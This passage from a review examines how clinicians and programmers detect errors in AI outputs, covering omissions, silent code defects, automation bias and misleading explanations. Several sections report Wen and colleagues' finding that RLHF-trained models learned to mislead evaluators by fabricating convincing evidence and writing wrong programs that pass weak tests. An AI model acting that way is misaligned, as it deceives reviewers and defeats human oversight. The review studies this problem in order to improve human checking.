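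There is less evidence about how often people notice omissions. In the chart review study, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments and reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations, so readers evidently notice some omissions. But if omissions are several times as common as hallucinations, physicians could overlook most of them and still report them more often. In Biro and colleagues' study of drafted replies to patients, doctors caught similar shares of omissions and factual errors, though only four drafts were flawed. It is plausible that omissions are harder for people to catch, and automated checkers struggle with them too, but these studies don't establish it.

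### Sound citations and a wrong conclusion

An AI explanation can cite only real studies, describe them accurately, and still reach a wrong conclusion, for example by leaving out a larger trial that found no benefit. Such errors often involve a missing study or a missing fact about the patient's situation, and no single source document contains everything the explanation should have included.

None of the experiments in the previous section isolates this kind of error. MEDEC comes closest, because many of its texts report a patient's symptoms correctly and then give a diagnosis that doesn't fit them. But the evidence against the diagnosis was in the text, so the two doctors who caught most of these errors didn't need to know about a study the text left out.

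Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found a related problem in answers to questions about long passages. Some answers defended a wrong choice with real quotations picked selectively from the passage. A reader who looks up such a quotation will find that it is genuine, but has to consider the rest of the passage to see that it misleads. The researchers noted that this made checking difficult even for people who tried to verify the evidence. But they gave examples and did not count how often people caught such answers, and the readers were not specialists. We therefore can't use these findings to estimate how often a doctor would catch a faulty synthesis of medical research.

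### Defects that pass the tests

Programmers can run AI-written code as well as read it, but tests reveal only the faults they cover. In *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues studied how people handle code that passes the available tests but is still wrong. Their 36 participants were 19 to 35 years old, and most described themselves as intermediate Python programmers.

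Each participant used an AI coding agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct function, one with a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and one with a "silent" defect that the checks did not detect. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass the checks before they could move on, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code was correct.

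Participants repaired 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. The rate varied widely by task. In one, the agent's billing code ignored refunds, and 9 of 12 participants fixed it. In another, the code was supposed to merge overlapping classes in the same room, but it also merged back-to-back classes. Only 1 of 12 participants fixed that. The code used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", and the error appeared only if someone tried two classes where one ended exactly when the other began.

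Very few of the failures came from not checking at all. Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks. In 23 of these they did something generic, such as rerunning the example provided or asking the agent to "check" its code. In 40 they examined a specific risk, and 35 of those efforts produced evidence of the defect. Participants misread that evidence five times. They recognized the defect the other 30 times and repaired it in 26 of those cases. They fixed two more defects by reading and editing the code directly, which brought the totals to 45% of defects detected and 39% repaired. In 34 of the 43 tasks that ended in failure, no check had exposed the problem.

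People who missed a defect rarely suspected it. They rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where the defect remained. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they repaired the defect and 4.12 when they didn't, a difference too small to show which code needed a second look. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for the defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. They gave these ratings after finishing, though, so finding a defect may have made them feel thorough. They also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, but part of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

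After the researchers showed participants how their three first-round solutions had performed, the repair rate rose from 28% to 51%. Participants were no more likely to carry out extra checks (about 91% in both rounds), but more of their checks addressed the task's requirements, and they interpreted the results better. As with edits to a discharge note, the number of people who did some checking was a poor guide to how many errors they caught. Practice, as well as the feedback, could explain some of the improvement.

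A visible failure seemed to make people more careful only briefly. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive because the second group had only six people. If the effect of a failure had simply worn off, the rate should have fallen to about 39%, the share of silent defects caught by participants who met them before that round's visible failure. Seeing the agent succeed might make people less careful than they were to begin with, but with six people, chance is at least as likely an explanation.

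### Errors that survive training

Human review can affect which errors a model makes, as well as which ones reach a patient or a user. Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a sample of outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the language model learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. If people penalize only the errors they notice, training may remove those and keep the ones they miss.

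If training removed errors in the same proportions as the clinicians did in the discharge trial, it would leave 4 of the 22 unsupported additions and 16 of the 22 wrong abbreviations. The model would make fewer errors, but the same clinicians, reading just as carefully, would catch about 38% of them instead of 55%, because most of the remaining errors would be wrong abbreviations, which they usually miss.

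Wen and colleagues tested whether training on approval can also make wrong answers more convincing. They compared each of two small language models before and after RLHF. One answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Neither group knew which version of the model had produced an output.

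After the model's training, people approved its outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the outputs were hardly more accurate. The table shows how often people rejected wrong outputs, using only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The researchers counted "50% confident" as a rejection, so these rates include some cases where people were undecided.

| Task and source of the training signal | Detection rate before RLHF | Detection rate after RLHF |
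|---|---|---|
| Questions, human judgments of similar arguments | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions, general preferences of chatbot users | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

Before training, the model sometimes contradicted itself or offered irrelevant evidence for a wrong answer. After training, it argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. In one case it made up economic statistics to support its answer, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Evaluators were no more careless with the trained model, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after it was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

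The programming result depends on an imitation of human judgment, because the researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train on. They instead rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because students in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, which the model had never seen. The programs were also more complicated and harder to read, which forced people to rely on testing. These defects emerged from training, whereas researchers inserted the similar ones that programmers faced in *Looks Fine to Me*.

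Both models had about seven billion parameters and are now several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The evaluators were also not experts with unlimited time. In a further test, the researchers rewarded the models for being correct instead of for winning approval. Accuracy improved, and the remaining wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from what the training rewarded, not from reinforcement learning itself. Replacing the raters with specialists would help only with errors that specialists can see. If doctors approved drafts at the rate they did in the discharge trial, training a model on their approval would do little to stop it from expanding abbreviations wrongly.

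## Why detection falls as the material becomes more complex

Specialists probably do miss more errors when the material is more complex, but the direct evidence for this is limited. In the experiment that comes closest to testing it, medical students missed a dangerous drug about as often on a list of eight prescriptions as on a list of three. The clearest drop in detection appears in older research on people who monitored automatic systems while doing other work.

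"Complex" can also mean at least four things. An explanation may be long, so each claim gets less attention. The case may be hard, so the reader is less sure what a right answer looks like. The steps of an argument may depend on one another, so the reader has to keep several in mind to judge one. Other work may compete for the reader's attention, however simple the explanation is. These often occur together. An AI system may write more about a puzzling patient, and the doctor who reads the answer may have ten other patients waiting. If the doctor misses an error, any of the four could be the cause, so it matters whether a study changed one and kept the others the same.

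### Dividing a fixed reading time

A simple model shows why length alone could matter. Suppose a reader has T seconds for an explanation with n claims, one of which is wrong, and spends the same time on each. If the reader is equally likely to notice the error in every second spent on the wrong claim, then

detection rate = 1 − exp(−T / (n × τ))

Here τ (tau) is the average time it takes to see what is wrong with the claim. The table uses illustrative values, T = 120 seconds and τ = 20 seconds, which don't come from any experiment.

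| Claims | Seconds per claim | Chance of noticing one wrong claim | Pairs of claims | Chance of noticing one contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 70% | 10 | 45% |
| 20 | 6 | 26% | 190 | 3% |
| 40 | 3 | 14% | 780 | Under 1% |

The last two columns concern a contradiction between two claims that each look fine alone. A reader who compares each of n claims with every other must check n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The last column assumes that checking a pair takes as long as checking a single claim.

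To keep a 70% chance of finding the wrong claim among 40, the reader would need 16 minutes instead of two. Longer explanations also tend to contain more errors. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong and the reader still spends two minutes, they miss an average of 0.03 errors in an explanation with five claims and 0.69 in one with 40, which is 23 times as many errors in an explanation eight times as long.

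The model leaves out a good deal. Experts spend more time on claims that look doubtful to them, and no amount of time will expose an error if they lack the necessary knowledge or access to the evidence. An extra step can make an explanation easier to check by showing where the reasoning went wrong, and Spitzer and colleagues found that step-by-step explanations helped radiologists. The model also doesn't account for false alarms, and it assumes that readers won't slow down when they have more to read.

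### Three drugs or eight

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested 120 students in the last two years of Australian medical degrees, who were not specialists but would soon be junior doctors. Each student read short patient histories and entered a list of drugs for each patient into a simulated prescribing system. One drug on every list was dangerous for that patient, and the student was supposed to leave it out. Short scenarios listed three drugs and long ones eight. Counting the patient's conditions, allergies, test results and so on, short scenarios contained six pieces of information that might interact, and long ones contained 17.

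The system sometimes gave alerts, each with a reason. In one condition, the alerts were correct. In another, the system gave no alert for the dangerous drug and warned against a safe one. In the third, the alerts were off. The students had no time limit and could open a drug reference that contained everything they needed. They had instructions to always check it because alerts were occasionally wrong. The table shows the share of students who prescribed the dangerous drug.

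| Alerts | Three drugs | Eight drugs | Three drugs and an interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 45.8% | 48.3% | 54.8% |
| Correct | 7.5% | 9.2% | 8.2% |
| Wrong | 79.2% | 75.0% | 79.3% |

Students did much worse when the alerts were wrong, but the length of the drug list did not significantly affect how many errors they missed in any condition. The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. With the alerts off, the results are compatible with anything from about 10 percentage points fewer misses on the long lists to 15 points more. Lyell and colleagues suspect that the lists of eight drugs were not different enough from the lists of three, since students missed nearly half of the errors even on the short lists.

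Another weakness of the comparison is that each scenario had a different error. Six scenarios had short lists and three had long ones. If the three errors on the long lists happened to be easier to spot, that could have hidden an effect of length.

False alarms may also have increased on the longer lists. The researchers tracked one safe drug on each list. With the alerts off, students failed to prescribe it 3.3% of the time on short lists and 12.5% of the time on long ones (p = 0.007). If they left it out because they thought it was dangerous, their ability to tell dangerous drugs from safe ones (d′) fell from about 1.9 to 1.2, even though they caught nearly as many dangerous drugs on the long lists.

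Some students may have accidentally skipped a line when copying a longer list, but a student who skipped the dangerous drug this way got credit for catching it. If all the missing safe drugs were skipped by accident, and students skipped dangerous drugs equally often, they actually spotted about 53% of the dangerous drugs on the short lists and 45% on the long ones. Whether or not the omissions were accidental, the longer lists probably did some harm that the table doesn't show.

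*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) used the system's logs from the same experiment to examine how the students checked. The median time was 2 minutes 45 seconds for a short list and 5 minutes 25 seconds for a long one. Among students who opened the drug reference, the share of time they spent reading it fell from 33.6% for short lists to 19.5% for long ones. That is roughly 55 seconds of checking for three drugs and 63 seconds for eight, or 18 and 8 seconds per drug. These figures are rough because the medians and percentages don't cover exactly the same scenarios. The students had no time limit, yet they spent hardly any more time in total checking the long lists, which is close to the model's assumption.

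However, the students missed fewer errors than the model predicts. With τ set to about 24 seconds, which fits the observed 54% detection rate on short lists, the model predicts only 28% on long lists, but the students caught 52%. This is probably because they chose well what to look up. In the logs, the number of students who opened the reference page for the dangerous drug did not differ significantly between long and short lists. Readers can compensate for length in this way only if the error looks doubtful at first glance. This would help little with the wrongly expanded abbreviations in the discharge drafts, which gave doctors no reason to check them.

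### Longer and more detailed explanations

The students faced more material to check, but the alerts themselves stayed short. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, varied the explanation instead, and their participants were specialists: 17 radiologists, five oncologists and six others who work on breast cancer diagnosis, with an average of about nine years' experience. The clinicians classified breast images as healthy, benign or malignant, ten at a time. They began without AI and then saw four versions of its advice in order of increasing detail:

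- the AI's answer alone
- the answer with a probability for each of the three classes
- the same, with the estimated location of any tumor
- the same, with high-confidence and low-confidence estimates of the location

Clinicians' accuracy was about 74% when the AI gave only its answer, and hardly changed when it added probabilities. Accuracy was 7.3 percentage points lower when the AI showed the tumor's location and 6.8 points lower with the most detailed version. Clinicians also took about 55% longer per image with the most detailed version than with the answer alone, and found it harder to understand. All four versions gave better results than no AI.

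The added explanation may have made the clinicians less accurate, but the study's design can't rule out other causes. Every clinician saw the versions in the same order, so tiredness or harder images in the later rounds could have lowered accuracy. The results also don't separate the AI's right suggestions from its wrong ones, so the clinicians may have missed more of its errors or rejected more of its correct answers. With the most detailed version, they agreed with the AI slightly less often. The AI had been 81% accurate in earlier testing, better than the clinicians managed with its help, so rejecting more of its advice could easily have lowered their accuracy. That doesn't explain the drop when the AI first showed the tumor's location, because agreement did not fall at that stage.

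The kind of information an explanation adds may matter more than the amount. A companion paper, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), reports that high confidence scores made clinicians trust the AI more, follow it too readily and diagnose less accurately. Low scores made them slower and less likely to agree with it. Some kinds of explanation also increased stress. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) examines the same trade-off between efficiency and accuracy in ophthalmologists, who are also specialists.

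None of these clinicians had to read a long argument. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, gave people long arguments to read, but recruited them from an online panel without selecting for expertise. The explanations came from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out lengthy reasoning before it answers. One group of 25 read its raw reasoning on five questions about which events overlapped in time, and another 25 read summaries of under 100 words. The raw reasoning scored 4.65 for mental demand and 4.58 for frustration, compared with 2.87 and 2.04 for the summaries. Readers also found the steps in the raw reasoning harder to follow.

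Bhambri and colleagues' result makes it plausible that people checking raw reasoning will tire or give up sooner than people reading a summary, but the study did not test whether anyone noticed errors. Readers of the summary might not catch more errors, since a summary can leave out the step that went wrong.

*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that readers also had more confidence in a model's answers when the explanations were longer, even though those answers were no more accurate. These readers were not specialists in the subjects either. *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, which analyzed DeepSeek R1's answers to medical questions, found that longer outputs were more likely to be wrong. A doctor who found long answers reassuring could therefore put more trust in the ones more likely to be wrong. The paper proposed showing clinicians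 the length of the model's reasoning to help them judge it.

The link between length and error also makes everyday data hard to interpret. If doctors miss more errors in long answers, the length may have tired them. Or the model may have written more because the question was hard, in which case they would have missed the errors in a short answer too.

### Harder cases

Hard cases are difficult to check, and extra time may not help. Readers judge an explanation partly by comparing it with what a right answer should look like, and in a hard case they may not know. Right and wrong explanations then seem more alike, so d′, the signal detection measure of how well readers can tell them apart, falls. The AI is also more likely to be wrong on hard cases, as GPT-4o was on the clinical case questions in the trainee study.

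In a 2014 study, Goddard and colleagues tested how case difficulty affected practicing general practitioners. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP's Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019), the doctors each prescribed for 20 hypothetical patients, saw simulated advice that was sometimes wrong, and could then change their prescription. A panel of practitioners had rated the difficulty of the cases. Lyell and colleagues report that before seeing any advice, the doctors were less accurate on difficult cases than on medium ones. Wrong advice led some of them to abandon a correct prescription, but difficulty had no effect on how often this happened.

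This is the closest thing to a direct test in specialists, and it does not support the idea that hard cases make doctors easier to mislead. But the measure may have hidden part of the effect. It counted only doctors who changed from a right answer to a wrong one, and fewer doctors started with the right answer on difficult cases. Those who did were probably the ones who knew most about the problem, and so the hardest to mislead. The measure also missed doctors who began with a wrong prescription and accepted different wrong advice, although they too had failed to detect an error.

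Reviews of the literature are less reassuring. Ethical Psychology (2026) reprints the abstract of an earlier review by Goddard and colleagues, which lists workload, task complexity and time constraints among the factors that influence automation bias. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites work by Heudel and colleagues that describes automation bias as particularly pronounced in ambiguous cases, under time pressure, and when the condition is uncommon among the patients seen. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera call the evidence on task complexity mixed, which seems fairer given the experiment with the general practitioners.

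### Steps that depend on one another

Suppose an AI works out a drug dose in ten steps. It uses a patient weight of 80 kilograms to estimate kidney function in step 2, but 60 kilograms to calculate the dose in step 9. Both steps are plausible and their arithmetic is right, so a doctor who checks them one at a time will find nothing wrong. To notice the inconsistency, the doctor has to remember the first weight when reading step 9. Working memory holds only about four chunks of information, so the doctor may well have forgotten it by then.

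In an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo (2007), as Lyell and colleagues describe it, people monitored a system for readings outside the normal range. They performed worse when they saw raw numbers and had to remember the critical values for four kinds of reading than when they watched gauges with the danger zones marked. The task was much simpler than following a medical argument, but the result suggests that showing the relevant limit next to each value would help a reviewer more than merely showing fewer values.

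The model counts every pair of facts, which overstates the difficulty for an experienced reader. A short scenario in the prescribing experiment had 15 possible pairs and a long one had 136, but missed errors did not increase nearly as much. Prescribers don't compare every drug with every blood test, because medical knowledge and the drug reference narrow the search to a few known conflicts. Someone reading a new argument by an AI has no such list of which steps might conflict, so the model may fit a long chain of reasoning better than it fits a drug chart.

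In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed studies to see whether automation bias was linked to how complex it is to check the machine. They found 40 studies, six of them in health care, in which people could have verified the automation and done the task themselves, and they rated how complex the verification was. They found automation bias even in single tasks, although many researchers had believed it occurred only when people were doing several things at once. In single tasks, it typically occurred when people were making a diagnosis rather than monitoring a system, and when verification was complex.

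Later authors have treated this kind of association as a rule. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) states that users are more likely to defer to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to verify. The review of 40 studies gives good reason to expect more deference when checking is complex, but it can't show that the complexity causes it. Diagnosis differs from monitoring in many other ways, and few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with working unaided. When Lyell and Coiera helped to test the idea in the prescribing experiment, the expected rise in errors did not appear.

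### Other work competing for attention

In experiments that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993, non-pilots watched over an automatic engine monitor in a simulated cockpit while steering and managing fuel by hand. They missed failures of the monitor that people readily caught when watching it was their only task. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

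In this research, the operator was looking elsewhere when the machine failed, so he could miss the failure even without a complex explanation to follow. A doctor reading a written answer has an advantage over the cockpit operator because the answer stays on the screen. But the doctor has to choose to reread it, and may see nothing on the page that suggests a reason to.

The prescribing experiment tested a milder complication. While some students were looking up a drug, the system interrupted them with a dose calculation that required them to find and remember three pieces of information. The interruption had no significant effect on how many errors they missed. When the alerts were wrong, students missed errors at almost the same rate with and without an interruption. When alerts were off, the miss rate was 9 percentage points higher after an interruption, but this difference could be chance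 (p = 0.2).

The true effect may be larger than that. The analysis had to leave out students who never triggered the interruption, including 36 of the 120 who worked with the alerts off. The interruption came when a student viewed drug information, so the remaining 84 had all looked something up and were probably more careful than the full group of 120, with which they were compared to get the 9-point figure. Partly completed orders also stayed on the screen, so students could see where they had stopped. After an interruption like this, a person can give the task full attention again, whereas having a second patient who needs watching throughout is more like the cockpit experiments.

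Observations in hospitals fit the idea that competing work impairs performance. AHRQ's review of cognitive load cites a study by Westbrook and colleagues (2018), who followed emergency physicians at work and found that their errors were associated with interruptions, multitasking and fatigue. The physicians made these errors themselves, rather than failing to catch an AI's. Busy periods also bring sicker patients and more decisions, which may explain some of the association. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says that people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when the machine has usually been reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is nearly over.

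### Too much load or too little effort

The usual explanation for this decline is that complex material overloads working memory. According to AHRQ, studies have linked overload to mistakes and to falling back on default ways of thinking.

One result from the prescribing experiment does not fit this theory well. In a separate analysis from 2018, which Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera summarize, the students found the long lists more demanding than the short ones, as expected. But students who missed the dangerous drug experienced less cognitive load than those who caught it, the opposite of what one would expect if overload had been the main cause of the misses. Students who wrongly gave up a safe drug showed no such difference.

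In the logs, students who put in less effort also seem to have made more errors. Those who missed the dangerous drug spent 24.7% of their time in the drug reference, compared with 28.4% for those who didn't. Students spent 34% of their time there with alerts off, 27% with wrong alerts and 18% with correct ones, perhaps because they relied on the alerts for part of the checking. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera think it very likely that the reduced checking caused errors, because a student who never reads the warning in the drug reference can't act on it.

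However, a student who notices that a drug may be dangerous has to read more, weigh the risk and decide what to do, which takes time and makes the task feel harder. So the lower load could be a result of missing the error as well as a cause. Extra checking also doesn't always help. With alerts off, 35% of students prescribed the dangerous drug despite opening the reference that ruled it out, and 46% did so when the alerts were wrong. The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and suggest that people had withdrawn attention from what they were reading. Some students may instead have lacked the knowledge to apply what they read to the patient.

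Overload and low effort are also hard to separate because overload can lead to low effort. A student with eight drugs to look up may decide after two that a full check isn't worth the trouble. The student would then report a light load, even though the task was too demanding to do properly, because they skipped most of it. Students spent nearly the same time checking long and short lists, which is consistent with this explanation.

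A drop in reported workload is not proof of better checking. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested an AI system with 16 kidney and pregnancy specialists and trainees, who rated their workload from 0 to 100. The average fell from 51.5 to 45.7 for the seven junior clinicians and from 44.4 to 38.4 for the nine senior ones. The two drops are about the same size, although the paper describes the juniors' as particularly pronounced and only theirs was statistically significant. The groups differed more in how they used the system. Juniors used it to structure and speed up their analysis, while seniors spent extra time questioning it.

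Experts can also make worse judgments while feeling less burdened. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt less burdened and more confident, even when they changed a right answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases.

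It is therefore uncertain how much cognitive load harms specialists' performance. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality still treats an independent effect of cognitive load on diagnostic accuracy as a hypothesis to explore, and calls for better-designed studies that can causally link unsafe levels of load with diagnostic error. For AI explanations, researchers could give specialists short and long versions of the same case, with the same error in each, and pay half of the specialists for each error they find. If payment raised detection in the long version to the level in the short one, lack of effort would better explain the missed errors. If only a shorter text or a simpler argument helped, the specialists would probably have reached the limit of what they could keep track of.

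## How a plausible rationale makes a wrong answer harder to reject

Some reviewers miss errors because they check too little, but a plausible rationale can also persuade careful reviewers that a wrong answer is right. An explanation helps reviewers catch errors only if it tends to be less convincing when the answer is wrong. If a model can defend wrong answers as convincingly as right ones, its rationales give reviewers almost no evidence about whether an answer is correct.

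### What a sound-looking explanation is worth

Let *a* be the chance that an explanation looks sound to the reviewer when the answer is right, and *b* the chance that it looks sound when the answer is wrong. Let p be the chance that the answer is right before the reviewer reads the explanation. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

P(right, given a sound-looking explanation) = p × *a* / [p × *a* + (1 − p) × *b*]

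Suppose a system is right 80% of the time and *a* is 0.95. The table compares two values of *b* for a reviewer who judges by the explanation alone and rejects every answer whose explanation looks unsound.

| | *b* = 0.3 | *b* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the answer is right if the explanation looks sound | 93% | 81% |
| Chance the answer is right if the explanation looks unsound | 22% | 67% |
| Detection rate | 70% | 10% |
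| False alarm rate | 5% | 5% |
| d′ | 2.2 | 0.4 |

When *b* is 0.9, a sound-looking explanation should raise the reviewer's confidence by only one percentage point. A reviewer who believes that *b* is 0.3 will be 93% confident in answers with such explanations, although 19% of those answers are wrong. Unsound-looking explanations also become less useful as a warning. In the right-hand column, two-thirds of the answers that have them are correct, so a reviewer who rejects an answer for its poor reasoning will usually be making a mistake.

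Fluent models push *b* toward *a* because they can write coherent prose in support of almost any answer. Training on human approval can push *b* further, as it did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. It also matters whether a model chooses its answer before writing the explanation, as in two of the experiments below, because it is then writing to support that answer.

The value of *b* also depends on the reader, since a mechanism that looks reasonable to a student may look absurd to a specialist. The emergency physicians and trauma surgeons who read GPT-5's abstracts were 1.35 times as likely to act on a true one as on a false one. If willingness to act is a fair proxy for judging an abstract sound, that judgment would raise a prior of 80% that the abstract is true to only 84%.

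### Visible flaws that clinicians did not use

In principle, a heat map should have a low *b*, because it can show when a model has diagnosed pneumonia from the wrong part of an X-ray. The US Food and Drug Administration had this kind of check in mind when it called for models' logic to be transparent enough for clinicians to review, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

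*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the check works with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including the chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They diagnosed two cases without AI and six with an AI model's predictions. The predictions came from a standard model in three of those six cases and from a model the researchers had deliberately biased in the other three. About half of the participants also saw heat maps.

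One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age and then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted bones, whose density changes with age, instead of the lungs.

| | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no heat map | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 points |
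| Biased model, no heat map | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, which could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). At the top of that interval, they would have recovered nearly two-thirds of the loss, so the trial doesn't prove they were useless. But even then, clinicians would have done worse than with no AI, although the maps made the flaw about as visible as a heat map can.

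Sarah Jabbour, the first author, told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A clinician who thinks the colored area marks a region of general interest has no reason to distrust a map that highlights the collarbone. In the formula, *b* depends on what the reader can see in the explanation, and the maps apparently looked acceptable to many clinicians who could distinguish a lung from a rib.

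Jabbour and colleagues collected their data in 2022 and early 2023, and their participants were not radiologists. A later review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a compatible result among specialists. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, and their accuracy rose from 82.5% unaided to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding heat maps brought it to 88.5%, not a significant further gain. But that study used an ordinary model, and the averages don't show how the neurosurgeons did when the model was wrong.

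### Written reasons for wrong answers

Written explanations are easier to understand than heat maps, but in the best comparison of the two, they made wrong advice harder to reject. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: AI advice alone, advice with a heat map, advice with a written explanation, and advice with both. The advice named one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants believed they were using four different AI systems, but the same image classifier produced all the advice. A separate language component received the classifier's chosen finding and wrote an explanation describing evidence for it.

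Three radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained. Kayser and colleagues then split the explanations at the middle of the ratings and gave names to the four combinations:

| | Advice wrong | Advice right |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation in the lower half for correctness | Revealing | Confusing |
| Explanation in the upper half for correctness | Misleading | Convincing |

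In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lungs, but the radiologists rated its explanations highly. An explanation can describe a shadow accurately and still attribute it to the wrong cause.

Averaged over all the cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly. But when the advice was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with only a written explanation than with a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. In the misleading cases, text made them 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than no explanation did. In the confusing cases, they were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with the heat map, because they accepted right advice even when the reasons for it were poor.

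Both results suggest a general increase in agreement. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when it gave written reasons and 63.8% on average in the other conditions. In signal detection terms, the written reasons seem to have raised participants' threshold for objecting without helping them tell right advice from wrong.

The written explanations contained useful clues, since the three radiologists judged that those accompanying wrong advice generally had much less correct information. But the quality of an explanation affected participants' accuracy less when they read text than when they saw a heat map. So *b* was probably higher for these readers than it would have been for the radiologists.

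Participants nevertheless preferred the written explanations, ranking them first on average. They also judged the system with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations. A hospital that chose between the two by asking its doctors would probably pick written explanations, even though that format did worst when the AI was wrong.

When the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the advice, accuracy was highest with text and a heat map together, 7.1 points higher than with text alone and 4.5 points higher than with a heat map alone. One possible reason is that the two explanations can contradict each other. For example, a sentence about fluid at the base of the left lung is harder to accept when the heat map highlights the right shoulder.

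### What later experiments added

Kayser and colleagues used a specialized model that writes a sentence or so about an X-ray. Newer experiments with general-purpose language models have mostly confirmed that explanations increase agreement with wrong answers, though the evidence is more mixed for doctors than for students and the public.

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students to receive correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none while answering 25 questions modelled on the US medical licensing exam. Misleading explanations significantly lowered diagnostic accuracy, and correct explanations did not significantly raise it. The researchers intended the errors to sound plausible, and, as *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*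 points out, the students had not yet begun clinical training. Such readers have little knowledge to test a rationale against, so *b* may have been close to *a*.

The lack of a significant benefit is weaker evidence than the harm. With 37 students in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from correct explanations. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of students at a similar stage, found that AI helped most when students' own diagnoses were weakest, but that students did not reliably distinguish helpful influence from harmful.

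A misleading explanation also points the reader to a wrong answer, which could do harm on its own. To separate the two effects, researchers have to show some people the same answers without reasons. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) did this with 320 members of the public in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Each participant made 20 judgments, either on whether students would pass a course or on whether people earned more than a certain income. All participants saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right roughly 67% to 76% of the time. Some also saw a neutral explanation, a persuasive one or an extremely persuasive one.

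The explanations did not significantly change accuracy. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and much of the increase came from following wrong predictions. Extremely persuasive explanations, which used exaggerated and manipulative language, did not increase reliance further and, if anything, reduced it somewhat compared with neutral ones. Watching for overblown language may therefore not help reviewers, since a plain paragraph of reasons was enough to make people follow the AI more often.

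Marusich and colleagues examined right and wrong predictions separately only in an exploratory analysis, so that part of the result needs to be replicated. But it agrees with the preregistered experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), in which explanations also increased people's reliance on wrong answers.

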